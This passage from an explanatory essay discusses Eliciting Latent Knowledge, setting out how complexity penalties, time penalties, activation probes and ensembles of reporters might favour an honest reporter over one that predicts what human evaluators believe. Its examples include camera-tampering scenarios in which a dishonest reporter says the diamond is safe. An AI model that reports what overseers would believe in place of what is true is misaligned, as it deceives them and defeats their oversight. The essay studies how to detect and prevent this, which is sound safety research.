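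Christiano and colleagues examine whether a trainer could favour the honest reporter by penalising complexity. In the vault example, a reporter that predicts the evaluator's answers needs a model of everything a person knows about the situation, while an honest one needs only a way to translate each concept. The penalty would therefore favour honesty if the predictor were fairly simple. But translation may get harder as the predictor grows, while the model of the person stays the same size, so the penalty could favour the dishonest reporter if the predictor is large enough.

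A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising. An honest reporter could save time by reusing much of what the predictor has already computed, whereas a reporter that predicts people's answers has to work out their beliefs from scratch. The penalty favours honesty only if the training questions make those beliefs hard enough to work out, and the researchers had no method for finding such questions.

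In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the vault example, offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and does it faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the evaluator no longer sees it move. A reporter that predicts the evaluator's answer then switches suddenly from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", while an honest reporter still answers that it is gone.

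The proposal needs a way to tell when two situations are nearly the same, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's activations. But a predictor might represent the world in something like sentences, where a small change such as adding "not" greatly changes the meaning. The honest reporter's answers would then also change abruptly.

These counterexamples are limited evidence because Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. They set this standard to find methods that work for systems much more capable than current ones. A strategy that fails the standard may still work on every model anyone builds, so the optimists could be right in practice. But they would be relying on a claim about how training works that nobody has yet established.

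### What access to internals adds

Theorem 5.2 describes agents by their policies, so two agents that give the same answers in training count as equally good, whatever happens inside them. A trainer who can read their activations may be able to tell them apart. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe, for example, could still rank true and false claims in models that had learned to bluff.

However, they fitted that probe on questions whose answers they knew. A trainer who wants to read a model's beliefs about questions that nobody can check has to fit a probe on easier ones and hope that it generalises. Like any other reporter, the probe may have learned to detect either what is true or what people would believe. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone searching for a neuron that represents "there is a diamond" could find one that represents "a person thinks there is a diamond". The neuron's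 connections to other neurons might reveal the mistake. But if the concept is a complicated function of many activations, a flexible enough probe could construct the expected pattern by itself.

Simple probes have less freedom to do this, and some generalise surprisingly well. Canavan and colleagues trained a linear probe only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and only 0.67 on a model with 8 billion. The larger model's result is encouraging, but the researchers could measure it only because they knew which commands were malicious. In a real application without such labels, the probe could fail unnoticed.

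A trainer could also restrict which activations the reporter reads. The predictor has to compute what happens to the diamond before it can forecast the footage, so penalising a reporter for using later steps of the computation should favour an honest one. Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the penalty favours a dishonest reporter instead. A thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond permanently, and will go ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the predictor has represented the tampering, the dishonest reporter can use that to report that the diamond is safe, as people will believe. The honest reporter needs later steps, because the predictor has not yet computed whether the thief will take the diamond.

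They advise training many reporters with different data and penalties, and treating an action as unsafe if any of them reports tampering. If a reporter describes tampering that people could not have seen, it is probably not just predicting what people would say. This method requires only one honest reporter, but it would stop working if the trainer rewarded reporters for disagreeing or for raising alarms. Canavan and colleagues tested other ways of combining probes and found that these methods helped with some distracting features but did not solve the problem.

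Access to a model's internals makes the indifference premise false only if the trainer has independent reason to think that a reading of them reflects what the model believes. That reason could come from editing the activations and seeing the answer change, or from understanding how the model computes its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, and their theorem does not rule out that this could work.

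### The parallel with causal knowledge

The problem resembles the one a judge faces when choosing incentives. Neither Friedl and colleagues nor Miller and colleagues make this comparison, so it is an interpretation rather than a consequence of their theorems. The software company may not be able to tell from its records whether contributions build skill or merely accompany it, until it starts to reward contributions. Similarly, the engineer's 1,000 labels fit both an honest agent and one that predicts the engineer's judgements, because the two differ only when the engineer makes a mistake. More data of the same kind does not help in either case, and an agent that passes 10,000 short programs could still be following either policy.

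Neither result rules out success in a particular case. A company may find a rule that improves its applicants without knowing why it works, and a training run may produce an honest model without anyone being able to prove it. But neither the judge nor the trainer can guarantee success without information from outside the data.

An experiment can provide some of that information. The company can reward contributions for one group of applicants and measure whether their skill improves. The trainer can ask one engineer to plant bugs that a second engineer would miss, and use the first engineer's knowledge of the bugs as the labels. An agent that predicts what the second engineer would say will then lose reward.

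The trainer's experiment shows less than the company's. If skill rises in the rewarded group, the company has measured the effect it wanted to know about. But if an agent reports every planted bug, it may be honest, or it may be predicting what the engineer who planted them knows. To tell which, the trainer needs programs with bugs that neither engineer understands but that come to light some other way, such as when the program later crashes.
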